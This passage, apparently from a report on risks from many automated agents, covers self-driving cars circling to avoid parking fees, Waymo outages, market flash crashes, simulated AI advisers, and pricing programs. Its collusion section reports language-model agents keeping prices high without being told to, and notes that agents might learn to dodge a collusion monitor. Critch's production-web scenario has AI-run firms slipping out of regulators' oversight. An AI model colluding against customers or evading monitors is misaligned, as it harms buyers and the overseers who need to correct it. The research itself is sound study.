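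*The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) modelled what autonomous cars would do while their owners were at work in downtown San Francisco. Each car chose the cheapest of four options: the owner's usual parking, free street parking further away, the owner's home, or driving around until the owner called it back. Drivers who paid for parking paid an average of $2.94 an hour. Driving an electric car around could cost much less, especially at low speed.

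A car that is only passing time therefore has a reason to look for traffic jams. Millard-Ball simulated up to 7,500 circling cars. At each junction, a car turned onto the slowest street available, unless it was so full that the car might get stuck. With 4,000 cars, fewer than 15% of the number that park downtown at the busiest hour, they slowed one another to under 2 kilometres an hour. At that speed, driving around cost $0.48 an hour. The cars did not communicate, and none had to break a traffic rule.

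At that price, driving around was the cheapest option for 40% of trips. The average cost of parking, or of avoiding it, fell from $4.66 per trip to $0.48. Using a standard estimate of how drivers respond to parking prices, Millard-Ball calculated that this drop would increase car trips downtown by 98%. With travel to distant parking and aimless driving included, the total distance driven would increase by 106%.

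The 106% figure is much less certain than it looks. It comes from applying an estimate based on ordinary price changes to a 90% price cut, and other plausible estimates give figures from 62% to 152%. The model also leaves out how garages would change their prices and how other travellers would respond to the jams. Millard-Ball calls the result an illustration, not a prediction. When the cars did not seek out jams, only 6% of trips involved circling, but total driving still rose by about as much because free parking further away remained a cheap option.

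### What robotaxi fleets have done so far

In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim analysed 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis in California between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars carried passengers for 53.6% of those miles. This share rose from 36% in the first month to 55–57%, where it levelled off from mid-2025. The average empty distance per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8, but the share of miles that cars drove while waiting for a request showed no clear trend.

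This is close to what human drivers do. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that more than 40% of the miles in conventional ride-hailing are driven without a paying passenger. So far, automation does not seem to have made each taxi trip much more wasteful, and its effect on congestion will depend mainly on how many trips there are and what they replace. According to San Francisco's latest congestion report, quoted in Streetsblog (2026), ride-hailing caused about half of the increase in congestion between 2010 and 2016, and driverless services may have a similar effect.

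In July 2026 Waymo answered critics by saying that its empty driving in California was decreasing over time (Streetsblog, 2026). But according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), the share of miles its cars drove there without a rider was 47.9% from July to September, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in total, 18% more than in the previous quarter, while rides fell by 3%. By these figures, about 4.4 million of the 5.1 million additional miles were empty.

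Hubbard suggests several explanations, including a fleet that grew faster than demand and cars preparing for service in new areas. Both could be temporary, and September was Waymo's busiest month in the state. One quarter of data is too little to show that large fleets become less efficient. But having to pay for empty miles evidently did not keep a company from driving millions of them, and each one also burdens other road users.

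Individual cars became safer over the same period. Hubbard reports 201 collisions in the quarter, down from 291, even though the cars drove farther. Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter and is preparing to expand further, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Crash rates do not measure how many cars are on the road, so a city's streets could become more crowded even as the cars become safer.

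### One car that calmed a traffic jam

Automated cars can also reduce congestion that human drivers cause. On a busy road, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and a stop-and-go wave travels backwards through the traffic. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) studied this with 22 real cars on a circular track in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. Human drivers produced a wave without any obstacle. The researchers then let a computer control the speed of one car.

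That single car absorbed the wave by keeping a steadier speed than the traffic ahead of it. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that fuel use across all the cars fell by 43% and heavy braking by 98%. When the researchers turned the control off, the wave came back. So fewer than 5% of the vehicles changed the whole system's behavior, this time for the better.

A ring road is an unusually easy place to smooth traffic, because nobody can overtake, leave or join. On a motorway, another driver may move into the gap that a smoothing car leaves open, so the 43% saving from the ring is unlikely to carry over unchanged. *Control of multi-agent systems* also describes a test that put 100 controlled cars into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, which is a much better guide to real roads.

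The smoothing car on the ring and the circling car in Millard-Ball's simulation both respond closely to the traffic around them, but their designers gave them different goals. The buyer of a circling car keeps most of the savings on parking, while the benefits of smoothing go largely to the drivers behind. Without a rule or a payment, buyers therefore have more reason to want a car that circles.

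### When cautious cars all ask for help

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) said that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. This is sensible for one car, and the reply normally comes quickly.

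There were enough workers at first that afternoon, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal. Replies slowed down, and some cars stopped at junctions to wait for them, which added to the traffic on streets already in disorder. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more there, though the company notes that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

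SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled. Only 829 cars were in the area, so this figure probably counts stops rather than cars. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that one Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

The remote workers are the server in the queue described at the start of this section. Their team was large enough to handle independent requests from hundreds of cars, but not requests that all had the same cause. Each car followed a cautious rule, but together they created a hazard, much as the fourth premise predicts. Within weeks, the company found ways to reduce the risk. It now gets an alert when such requests surge, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need less help.

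### Crawlers, payments and cloud services

The web has a similar problem with crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk. AI companies use them to collect training data and to find answers for their users. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that its bandwidth use for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to automated programs that collect material for AI models.

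The cost of serving a page also depends on how popular it is. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular articles in data centres close to its readers, where it can deliver them cheaply. Crawlers read everything, including obscure pages that only the central servers hold. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, so a count of visitors would greatly understate the load from crawlers. The foundation pays for this load mainly out of donations, while the AI companies keep the benefit.

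Payments between programs are one possible answer to congestion. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up a large share of the world's websites, began testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers. The site replies to a request with a price, and the crawler pays or does not get the page. A standard called x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, lets a program attach a small payment to the web request itself. Counts of such payments are weak evidence of real demand, because one person can make two programs pay each other thousands of times at very little cost. It matters more for congestion whether the price makes crawlers skip pages they do not need.

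A single fault in a shared service can also affect many users. On 20 October 2025 a failure at Amazon's cloud business disrupted many apps and websites. According to Amazon, two automated processes interfered with each other and left an important database service without a working network address. Engineers restored the address within three hours, but by then the system that manages rented servers had built up a large backlog. Tasks expired before the system could finish them and then went back into the queue, so it made no progress. Engineers had to slow the flow of new work and restart parts of the system, and full recovery took until the afternoon.

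A backlog like this can build up when a queue's users keep retrying. When a website is down, programs often try again within seconds, whereas a person usually does something else. Large numbers of AI agents that retry automatically would make it harder to recover from such an outage, although AI agents did not cause this one.

On 18 November 2025, a database change at Cloudflare doubled the size of a file that the company's bot detection uses. Cloudflare sends new versions of this file to all the machines in its network every few minutes, and their software could not load a file that large. Many websites became unreachable at the same time, for several hours, because they had come to rely on the same defence against bots.

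### Adding capacity and charging for use

People have long known that they can deal with congestion by building more capacity or charging for what exists. Both work in the simple queue. Doubling the server's capacity to 200 requests a second cuts the time each request takes from 0.1 seconds to about 0.009 when 90 arrive every second. *Resource Augmentation* gives a more general result for networks in which every link behaves like this queue. If the network's capacity doubles, selfish users do at least as well, on average, as users of the original network would under perfect central control.

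This helps more with computers than with streets, because a cloud company can often add machines within minutes, while a city centre has little room for new roads. The result also assumes that the amount of traffic stays fixed. Faster roads attract new trips, and the Sacramento households show how much travel can increase when driving takes no effort. In Braess's case, a new road slows traffic even without any new drivers.

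Charging for use can eliminate the inefficiency in Pigou's example. A toll on the second road worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would make both roads equally attractive when 500 drivers use each. The average trip would fall from 60 minutes to 45. No driver would be better off at first, because those on the second road would pay a toll equal in value to the 30 minutes they save. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, so who benefits depends on how the city spends it.

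New York has tested this on a large scale. Since 5 January 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street at busy times. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the scheme and the city's subways and buses, counted about 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year than it expected without the charge, a fall of 11%. The revenue pays for improvements to public transport, so the authority has an interest in the scheme's success, but a 2006 trial in Stockholm supports the same conclusion. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth during the trial, rose again when it ended, and fell once more when the city brought the charge back in 2007.

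New York charges a private car once a day on entry, so a driverless car that is already inside could circle for eight hours at no extra charge. Millard-Ball recommends two charges: one for the time a vehicle occupies the street, moving or not, and one for distance or energy. A charge for distance alone would reward cars for crawling. In his example, where parking costs $4 an hour and circling costs $0.48, a time charge of $3.52 an hour would be enough to make a cost-conscious owner pay for parking. He also argues that cities should introduce such charges early, before there are many owners to oppose them.

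But politics makes early action difficult. New York State approved its charge in 2019, and Governor Kathy Hochul suspended the plan in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start at $15. It began half a year later at the lower price. Over the 29 months in Abdelhalim's data, Waymo's mileage in California grew by an average of 15% a month, which doubles it about every five months. If a city needs six years to introduce a charge, the traffic it planned for could change several times before the charge begins.

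Operators also have to identify whoever causes the cost before they can charge them. A camera can read a car's licence plate, but a web crawler can disguise itself as an ordinary visitor, and sites that tighten their checks risk turning away real readers. Even a perfect price favours users with more money. If a thousand AI agents working for a bank and one person looking for a doctor's appointment compete for the same server, a high price will clear the queue, but it may do so by driving the person away. Cities and website owners can reduce this disadvantage with discounts or a free allowance, as long as they can tell users apart.

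Prices are least useful against sudden failures with a common cause. A toll on remote assistance might have led Waymo to hire more staff in advance, but on the evening of the power cut the cars all needed help at once and could not wait for a cheaper hour. Charging websites more for Cloudflare's service would not have stopped the faulty file from spreading either. The useful measures in these cases are spare capacity, limits on automatic retries, and a second supplier that does not share the first one's faults. All cost money in normal times, and some of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for them.

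## Markets at machine speed

Programs replaced most human traders in financial markets well before today's AI agents existed, so these markets provide the longest record of what happens when a system without goals gets faster users. Most of these programs follow fixed rules and would not count as advanced AI. They are still useful evidence because three of the mechanisms that worry people about AI agents need little intelligence: programs react very fast, they react in similar ways, and they can learn to keep prices high.

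### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points and ended the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and share markets, published the official reconstruction, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

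The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Prices were already swinging that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had made another large sale within the previous twelve months, using human traders and programs that also took price into account, and the first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell.

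The 9% rule made the program sell faster whenever others traded more. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though nobody new wanted to own any.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little. Others bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. Once the high-frequency traders held as much as they wanted, they started selling too, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

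By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,700 a minute. At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, according to the official findings quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) in *The Flash Crash*. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.

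A second crisis hit individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell stopped trading because their programs were set to do so if prices moved too far. Brokers that usually fill small customers' orders themselves sent most of those orders to the exchanges instead. Few serious offers remained there, so some orders were filled at placeholder prices at which nobody had expected to trade. WatersTechnology reports trades at less than a penny and at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

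Each program seems to have done what its owner set it up to do, which supports the premise that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. The selling program carried out its order, the fast traders limited their holdings, and the firms that withdrew protected themselves against prices they did not trust. An early version of *The Flash Crash* found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. However, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing large orders that he intended to cancel. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

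The regulators concluded, in a passage reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), that a large automated sale can cause extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores price. They added that heavy trading is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb more. Both points concern how selling programs are designed. A program that slowed down when the price fell would have put much less pressure on the market, but it would have taken longer and perhaps left the fund unprotected.

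### What trading halts can do

The five-second pause is the most encouraging part of this episode because it shows that an automatic limit can act as fast as the trading it limits. People could not have met and agreed on a response in that time, but the exchange had written the rule in advance. Still, a single case is weak evidence that the pause caused the recovery, because falling prices also attract buyers eventually.

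After the crash, US regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares whose prices move outside a set band. On 24 August 2015, during another sharp fall, these rules stopped trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. The halts protected people from absurd prices, but they also made it hard for traders to work out what many of the funds were worth, because those funds hold baskets of shares and some of the shares were not trading.

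Halts can also provoke the selling they are supposed to stop. In January 2016 China began to halt its stock market for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and to close it for the day after a fall of 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days of the year, and the regulator then suspended the scheme. A trader who expects trading to end for the day at a 7% fall has good reason to sell at 6%. In the United States, market-wide halts start at a 7% fall and the market closes for the day only at 20%, so traders have less reason to rush to sell.

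### The race to be first

The E-mini trades in Chicago, while a fund that holds the same shares trades on exchanges near New York. If one price jumps, the other should follow, but for a moment it is out of date, and whoever trades on it first makes an almost certain profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how long such gaps between the two prices lasted. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. The average profit from a gap hardly changed, so traders had to be much faster to earn the same amount.

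Trading firms spent heavily to trade faster. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a privately built fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York that cost $300 million and opened in 2010. It cut the round-trip time for a signal from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave towers made it obsolete within a few years.

Suppose ten equally fast firms watch both markets, and one of them has an offer in New York to sell at the old price. When the price in Chicago jumps, that firm tries to cancel its offer while the other nine try to accept it. The exchange handles messages in order of arrival, so on average the firm cancels in time in one case out of ten. It covers its losses in the other nine by charging all its customers a slightly higher price. If every firm spends $30 million to become a millisecond faster, the odds stay the same and the industry is $300 million poorer, but a firm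 that refuses to spend will lose almost every race.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used message records from the London Stock Exchange, which include the failed attempts of traders who came second. They estimated that races between high-frequency traders cost investors about $5 on a trade of $100,000. If the same holds elsewhere, the total is around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

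However, automation has made trading cheaper for most people. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied a 2003 change that let programs follow prices on the New York Stock Exchange more closely. The exchange introduced the change for some shares before others, so they could compare the two groups. For large companies' shares, more automated trading narrowed the gap between the prices at which people could buy and sell.

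These two findings are compatible. A program that updates prices all day replaces expensive human work, and customers share the saving. Cutting a reaction time from 97 milliseconds to 7 mainly changes which firm gets a profit. Little would be lost if a rule could remove the gains from faster reactions while keeping those from automation.

Budish and colleagues propose such a rule, under which an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them together at a single price. Being a millisecond faster than other traders would help only when news arrives in the last millisecond of the interval, or 1% of the time. When several traders see the same news within an interval, they have to outbid one another, so the profit goes to the people they trade with. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues add that firms would offer to trade larger amounts under this rule,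 which should make small flash crashes less likely.

The direct drawback is a delay of at most a tenth of a second, which few investors would notice. But batches work best if all the exchanges that trade an asset run them at the same moments, and an exchange that earns money by selling fast connections has little reason to go first. The evidence for the proposal comes mostly from theory and from data on ordinary markets. Taiwan's stock exchange showed that the method is practical by filling orders in batches every few seconds for years, but it switched to continuous trading in 2020.

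Batch auctions would also have done little about the main cause of the 2010 crash. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume regardless of price would keep selling that way in a market that clears ten times a second. Batch auctions address the speed race, but markets would still need trading halts and better-designed selling programs.

### When traders make the same mistake

Speed does less damage when trading programs react differently, because one can buy what another sells. The danger grows in a monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models.

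Suppose 1,000 traders each estimate what a share is worth, and their errors have the same typical size, or standard deviation. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out. The standard deviation of the total error is the square root of 1,000, or about 32 times that of one trader. If each pair of traders has a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation for *N* traders is

√(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*)

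times that of one. For 1,000 traders and a correlation of only 0.1, this is the square root of 100,900, or about 318. A weak tendency to err together has made the total error ten times as large.

Equivalently, the traders' average is as reliable as the average of *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent traders.

| Correlation between traders | Total error of 1,000 traders, as a multiple of one trader's | Equivalent number of independent traders |
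|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 105 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 318 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 707 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

Adding more traders barely helps. With a correlation of 0.1, a million traders are still worth only about ten independent ones.

People also make correlated errors, so AI raises the risk only if programs are more alike than the people they replace. An experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) suggests that they are less alike. It gave large language models a test that researchers had earlier run on financial professionals, in which each participant gets a private clue about an asset and can also see what others did. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their own clue 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Chains of copying appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions, compared with about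 20% for people.

This is good news about copying, but trades can be correlated for other reasons. Two programs that run on the same model can misread an announcement in the same way without seeing each other's trades. Participants in the experiment received different clues, whereas most programs in a real market read the same news and prices.

### A simulated market of AI advisers

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents manage many people's savings. The simulation has 20 assets, based on the daily returns of large US companies from 1990 to 2022. Each client's agent runs on one of a few language models and trades on its views about the assets. Those views combine the client's circumstances, an error common to all the models and an error specific to the agent's own model.

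The agents also follow safety rules. Half of them sell when prices swing more than the client can tolerate, and about a third halve the client's holdings after a loss of 15%. Clients consult their agents more often after large market moves. When the agents as a group sell more than they buy, prices fall.

Kohli took the providers' shares from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. With these shares, the correlation between two agents' views is about 0.49, so the agents are equivalent to only about two independent investors, however many clients there are. Even if a very large number of providers shared the market equally, the agents would be equivalent to only 3.5 independent investors, because different models still share some errors.

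The high level of agreement among the agents did not cause crashes in the simulation. Kohli measures danger by how far the agents' own trading pushes the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. That drop was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. How concentrated the agents were on one provider made almost no difference.

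An agent that wants to buy one share usually funds the purchase by selling another. If all agents like the same company, its shares become overpriced, but the market as a whole hardly moves. A market-wide fall requires agents to sell everything at once, and the safety rules make them do that. The same advice caused roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much damage when agents checked portfolios daily and traded immediately as when they reviewed clients monthly on different days.

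A provider's failure moved the market much more when that provider served a larger share of the agents. Kohli gave the agents of one provider a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. The market fell by 1.05% if the provider served 80% of the agents, by 0.67% if it served 40%, and by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. Similarly, in outages of shared web services, the number of customers on one supplier determined how far a single fault could spread.

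The remedies that worked changed the safety rules and the timing of trades.

| Change | Effect on the market-wide fall | Cost or side effect in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | None measurable | No measurable cost to clients |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | 12% larger | Clients lose the equivalent of 2.3% a year |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller | Clients save on trading costs |
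| Different selling thresholds for different agents | 52% smaller | No measurable cost to clients |
| Cap on the agents' daily trading when it surges | 27–59% smaller | The strictest cap applies on over half of all days |
| The last three together | 63% smaller | The cap applies on 0.7% of days |

The best remedy also depended on the agents' selling rule. Varying the thresholds worked well against agents that sell when prices swing, and slower trading worked better against agents that sell after a loss. A regulator would therefore need to know which rules the agents follow.

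The damage would be hard to see in advance, because the agents barely changed the simulated market's ordinary volatility. It was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. Kohli found that the agents' combined trading, together with public prices, predicted the size of later falls far better than the providers' market shares did. A regulator could collect the combined trading figure from firms without learning what any single client had traded.

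Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The 20 shares fell by 39.7% from peak to trough in 2020, and the agents deepened that fall by 8.6 percentage points in the replay. In the 2008 replay, the final low was slightly less deep with the agents, which had sold early and bought back some of their shares before the bottom. These results suggest that automated advisers are most dangerous in sudden crashes.

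These results come from one author's simulation, in which agents follow fixed formulas instead of running on real language models. The simulation also leaves out investors who would notice forced selling and buy at low prices, which could considerably reduce the damage. The evidence that the combined remedy costs clients nothing is also weak. In further tests, its effect ranged from a loss of about 1% a year to a gain of 2.7%, and none of these estimates ruled out zero.

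The main mechanism has a precedent, however. As Kohli notes, investors in October 1987 had $60–90 billion under formulas that sold shares when prices fell, and a few institutions accounted for much of the selling in that month's crash. Those formulas were simple, and many of their users had bought the same product. Whether many investors use the same selling rule seems to matter most, and language models could lead them to do so.

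### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Programs can also harm people in a calm market by keeping prices up, and their speed is part of the reason. Suppose two petrol stations on a lonely road equally split sales of 10,000 litres a day. If they compete hard, each earns 4 cents a litre, or €200 a day. If both keep prices high, each earns 10 cents a litre, or €500 a day.

Now one station cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers. It earns €900 a day until the other responds, after which both fall back to €200. If the owner across the road checks prices once a week, the cut brings in an extra €2,800 before the price war starts, and the war takes more than nine days to cancel that gain. If a program responds within an hour, the cut brings in only about €17 extra, which the war cancels in 80 minutes. Neither station then has a reason to lower its price, even if they never discuss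 it.

It was unclear whether pricing programs would learn to collude by themselves until Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) tested it in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They let two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each tried out prices, recorded the profits and gradually shifted toward the prices that had earned more. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Their profits rose roughly 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both returned to the high price over the next few rounds.

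The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, more than any shop could run with real customers. According to the literature review in *Institutional AI*, the stability of such results depends on timing and on what the programs can observe. In some studies, the programs may have appeared to collude only because they hadn't tried enough prices.

Evidence from real markets came from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu could not see which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often and how quickly stations changed their prices. According to their 2020 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, stations that seemed to have adopted the software raised their margins by about 9% on average if they had competitors nearby, but not if they had none.

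The clearest comparison was between areas with exactly two stations, where margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software but stayed the same if only one did. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted it. The difference and the delay both fit programs that slowly learn not to undercut each other. If the software had just been better at judging what drivers would pay, a station without competitors should have gained as well. The main weakness is that the researchers had to infer which stations used the software.

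Language models don't need long practice to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents running on GPT-4, then a leading model, set prices for 300 rounds. The agents soon reached prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions affected how high prices went, even though no version mentioned collusion. A shop owner could therefore write an innocent-looking instruction and get a program that avoids competing on price.

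*Institutional AI* examined another form of collusion, and ways to prevent it, in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms run by language models could each make several goods. In earlier work by Lin and colleagues (2024), such firms had divided the goods between them, so each faced little competition for the goods it made. The new experiment covered six pairings of models, with 90 runs under each of three sets of rules.

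Without a rule against collusion, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. Under the third set of rules, a separate program checked public market results for signs of collusion and imposed penalties announced in advance. Severe collusion then fell to five of 90 runs (5.6%), and the average score on the study's collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8.

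So the agents responded to penalties much more than to instructions. The result is promising, but it comes from the people who designed the penalty scheme. The penalties and the scores both depended on visible features of the market, such as how far each firm specialised. Agents could learn to avoid showing these features while still limiting competition. The scheme also requires someone who can see every firm's output and has the authority to punish, which is easier to arrange in a simulation than among real companies.

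### What competition law can reach

Competition law deals well with people who use programs to carry out a price-fixing agreement, because the agreement itself is illegal. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers. They had written pricing programs to carry out the deal.

The petrol stations in the example are much harder to prosecute. American law against price-fixing requires an agreement, and setting a high price because a rival will match any cut is generally legal. European law also covers looser forms of coordination but still requires some contact between firms. If two programs learn separately to keep prices high, there may be no message to find and no person who intended the result.

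Authorities have had more success where competitors share a supplier. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and could train its models only on data at least a year old. These terms restrict the shared information and do not require proof of what each landlord intended. But landlords would lose some accuracy in their pricing, and the terms would not cover programs that learn only from public prices.

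A broader ban on matching competitors' prices would catch those programs too, but it would also catch ordinary competition that customers want, such as a shop lowering its price because a rival did. A court would have to test how a price-matching program reacts to work out whether it also discourages rivals from cutting their prices in the first place.

Customers could also have their own shopping agents. If these compared every seller, customers would switch faster, which would make undercutting more profitable. *Institutional AI* cites Affonso (2026) for a less hopeful possibility. Shopping platforms and sellers might separately learn to exploit the same biases in these agents, and customers would pay more without any agreement between the two.

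### How far finance has come

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, published in April 2026, the committee saw little evidence that financial firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. For example, few firms seemed to use it for core trading or lending decisions. An important reason was that firms thought such systems too unpredictable for this work.

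The committee also expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly, as the technology improves and firms change their minds about it. It warned that firms may ignore externalities, such as more payment fraud or sharper market movements, when they decide whether to use AI agents. This is close to the argument about non-agentic systems, although the committee presented it as a possibility to investigate.

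Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in June that firms still use autonomous AI in trading mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research (*Agents of change*, Breeden 2026). But agents that respond to the same triggers in similar ways could make price swings worse in a crisis. The Bank is running experiments with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden also raised the idea of market-wide "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

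Breeden of the Bank of England doubted that a person could approve everything AI agents do, and said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind. In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers read this as a possible change of policy, since the Bank had said for years that existing rules were sufficient.

Britain already has a regime for supervising "critical third parties", the outside suppliers on which many financial firms depend. It could apply to a dominant provider of AI models or cloud computing, the kind of supplier whose failure did so much damage in Kohli's simulation. But as of April 2026 the government had not yet placed any company under the regime, according to *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026). A Labour member of Parliament complained that the powers were "sitting unused", and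 a minister replied that the first decisions would come that year.

AI poses more immediate dangers to finance than trading agents. Breeden was more worried about AI that finds weaknesses in banks' computer systems. When the Bank published its next stability report in July, *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) listed three AI threats: a possible stock market bubble, cyberattacks, and the complex and opaque debts of AI companies.

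## Competition that no participant controls

In the 2010 crash, most trading programs did roughly what their owners had set them up to do, and the market still failed for about half an hour. The fourth premise is that making each agent safe does not make their combined effect safe. This would matter much more if competition could push a whole economy, over years, towards a state that nobody in it wants.

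Competition can leave everyone worse off even when every AI involved is aligned with its owner. Suppose a town has 100 residents, and each owns one workshop. Dumping waste in the river saves a workshop $100 a year and costs the town $300, or $3 for each resident. An owner who dumps therefore gains $97, whatever the others do. But if all 100 dump, each saves $100 and loses $300, ending up $200 worse off. If every workshop had an AI manager that did exactly what its owner wanted and hid nothing, each manager would still advise dumping unless the other owners would agree to stop too.

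So the premise is logically true. But the owners can all see the river and can meet to negotiate an agreement, which AI managers could even draft. AI researchers disagree about whether competition among advanced AI systems would be much harder to stop than the owners' competition, and whether it could end in catastrophe.

### What "robust" and "agent-agnostic" mean

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch explains his idea of a robust agent-agnostic process with the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because, if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people lead and follow at different times, and the group still arrives at the same place. Critch says it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep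 one member away. Similarly, he thinks that correcting or shutting down a single AI company might be harder, and achieve less, than changing the conditions under which all of them compete.

A robust process probably has some kind of control loop that corrects departures from its course, as a thermostat corrects the temperature. Competition can do this in a market, because a firm that produces more slowly than its rivals loses customers and then either speeds up or shrinks. Critch advises against treating the process itself as an agent.

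He also describes a "flash war" between two countries that each promise to answer any attack with total retaliation. In one version, the detection systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people monitor the systems' output under public orders to retaliate. A malfunction starts the war in both versions, so adding a person makes little difference if the orders leave no room for judgement. More reliable detectors would help, and so would ending the mutual threats.

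### The production web

Critch's main example is a fictional economy that he calls the production web. In the first version, it develops as follows:

1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's accounts and messages and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Firms that hold back fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.
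3. Highly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another, because they make deals faster than other firms. Together with robotic factories, they can operate without any outside input.
4. One of these firms develops an engineering version of the software. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all the remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
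5. The firms stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they need. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to prove in court that the firms harm anyone.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms' well-defended facilities for their basic needs.
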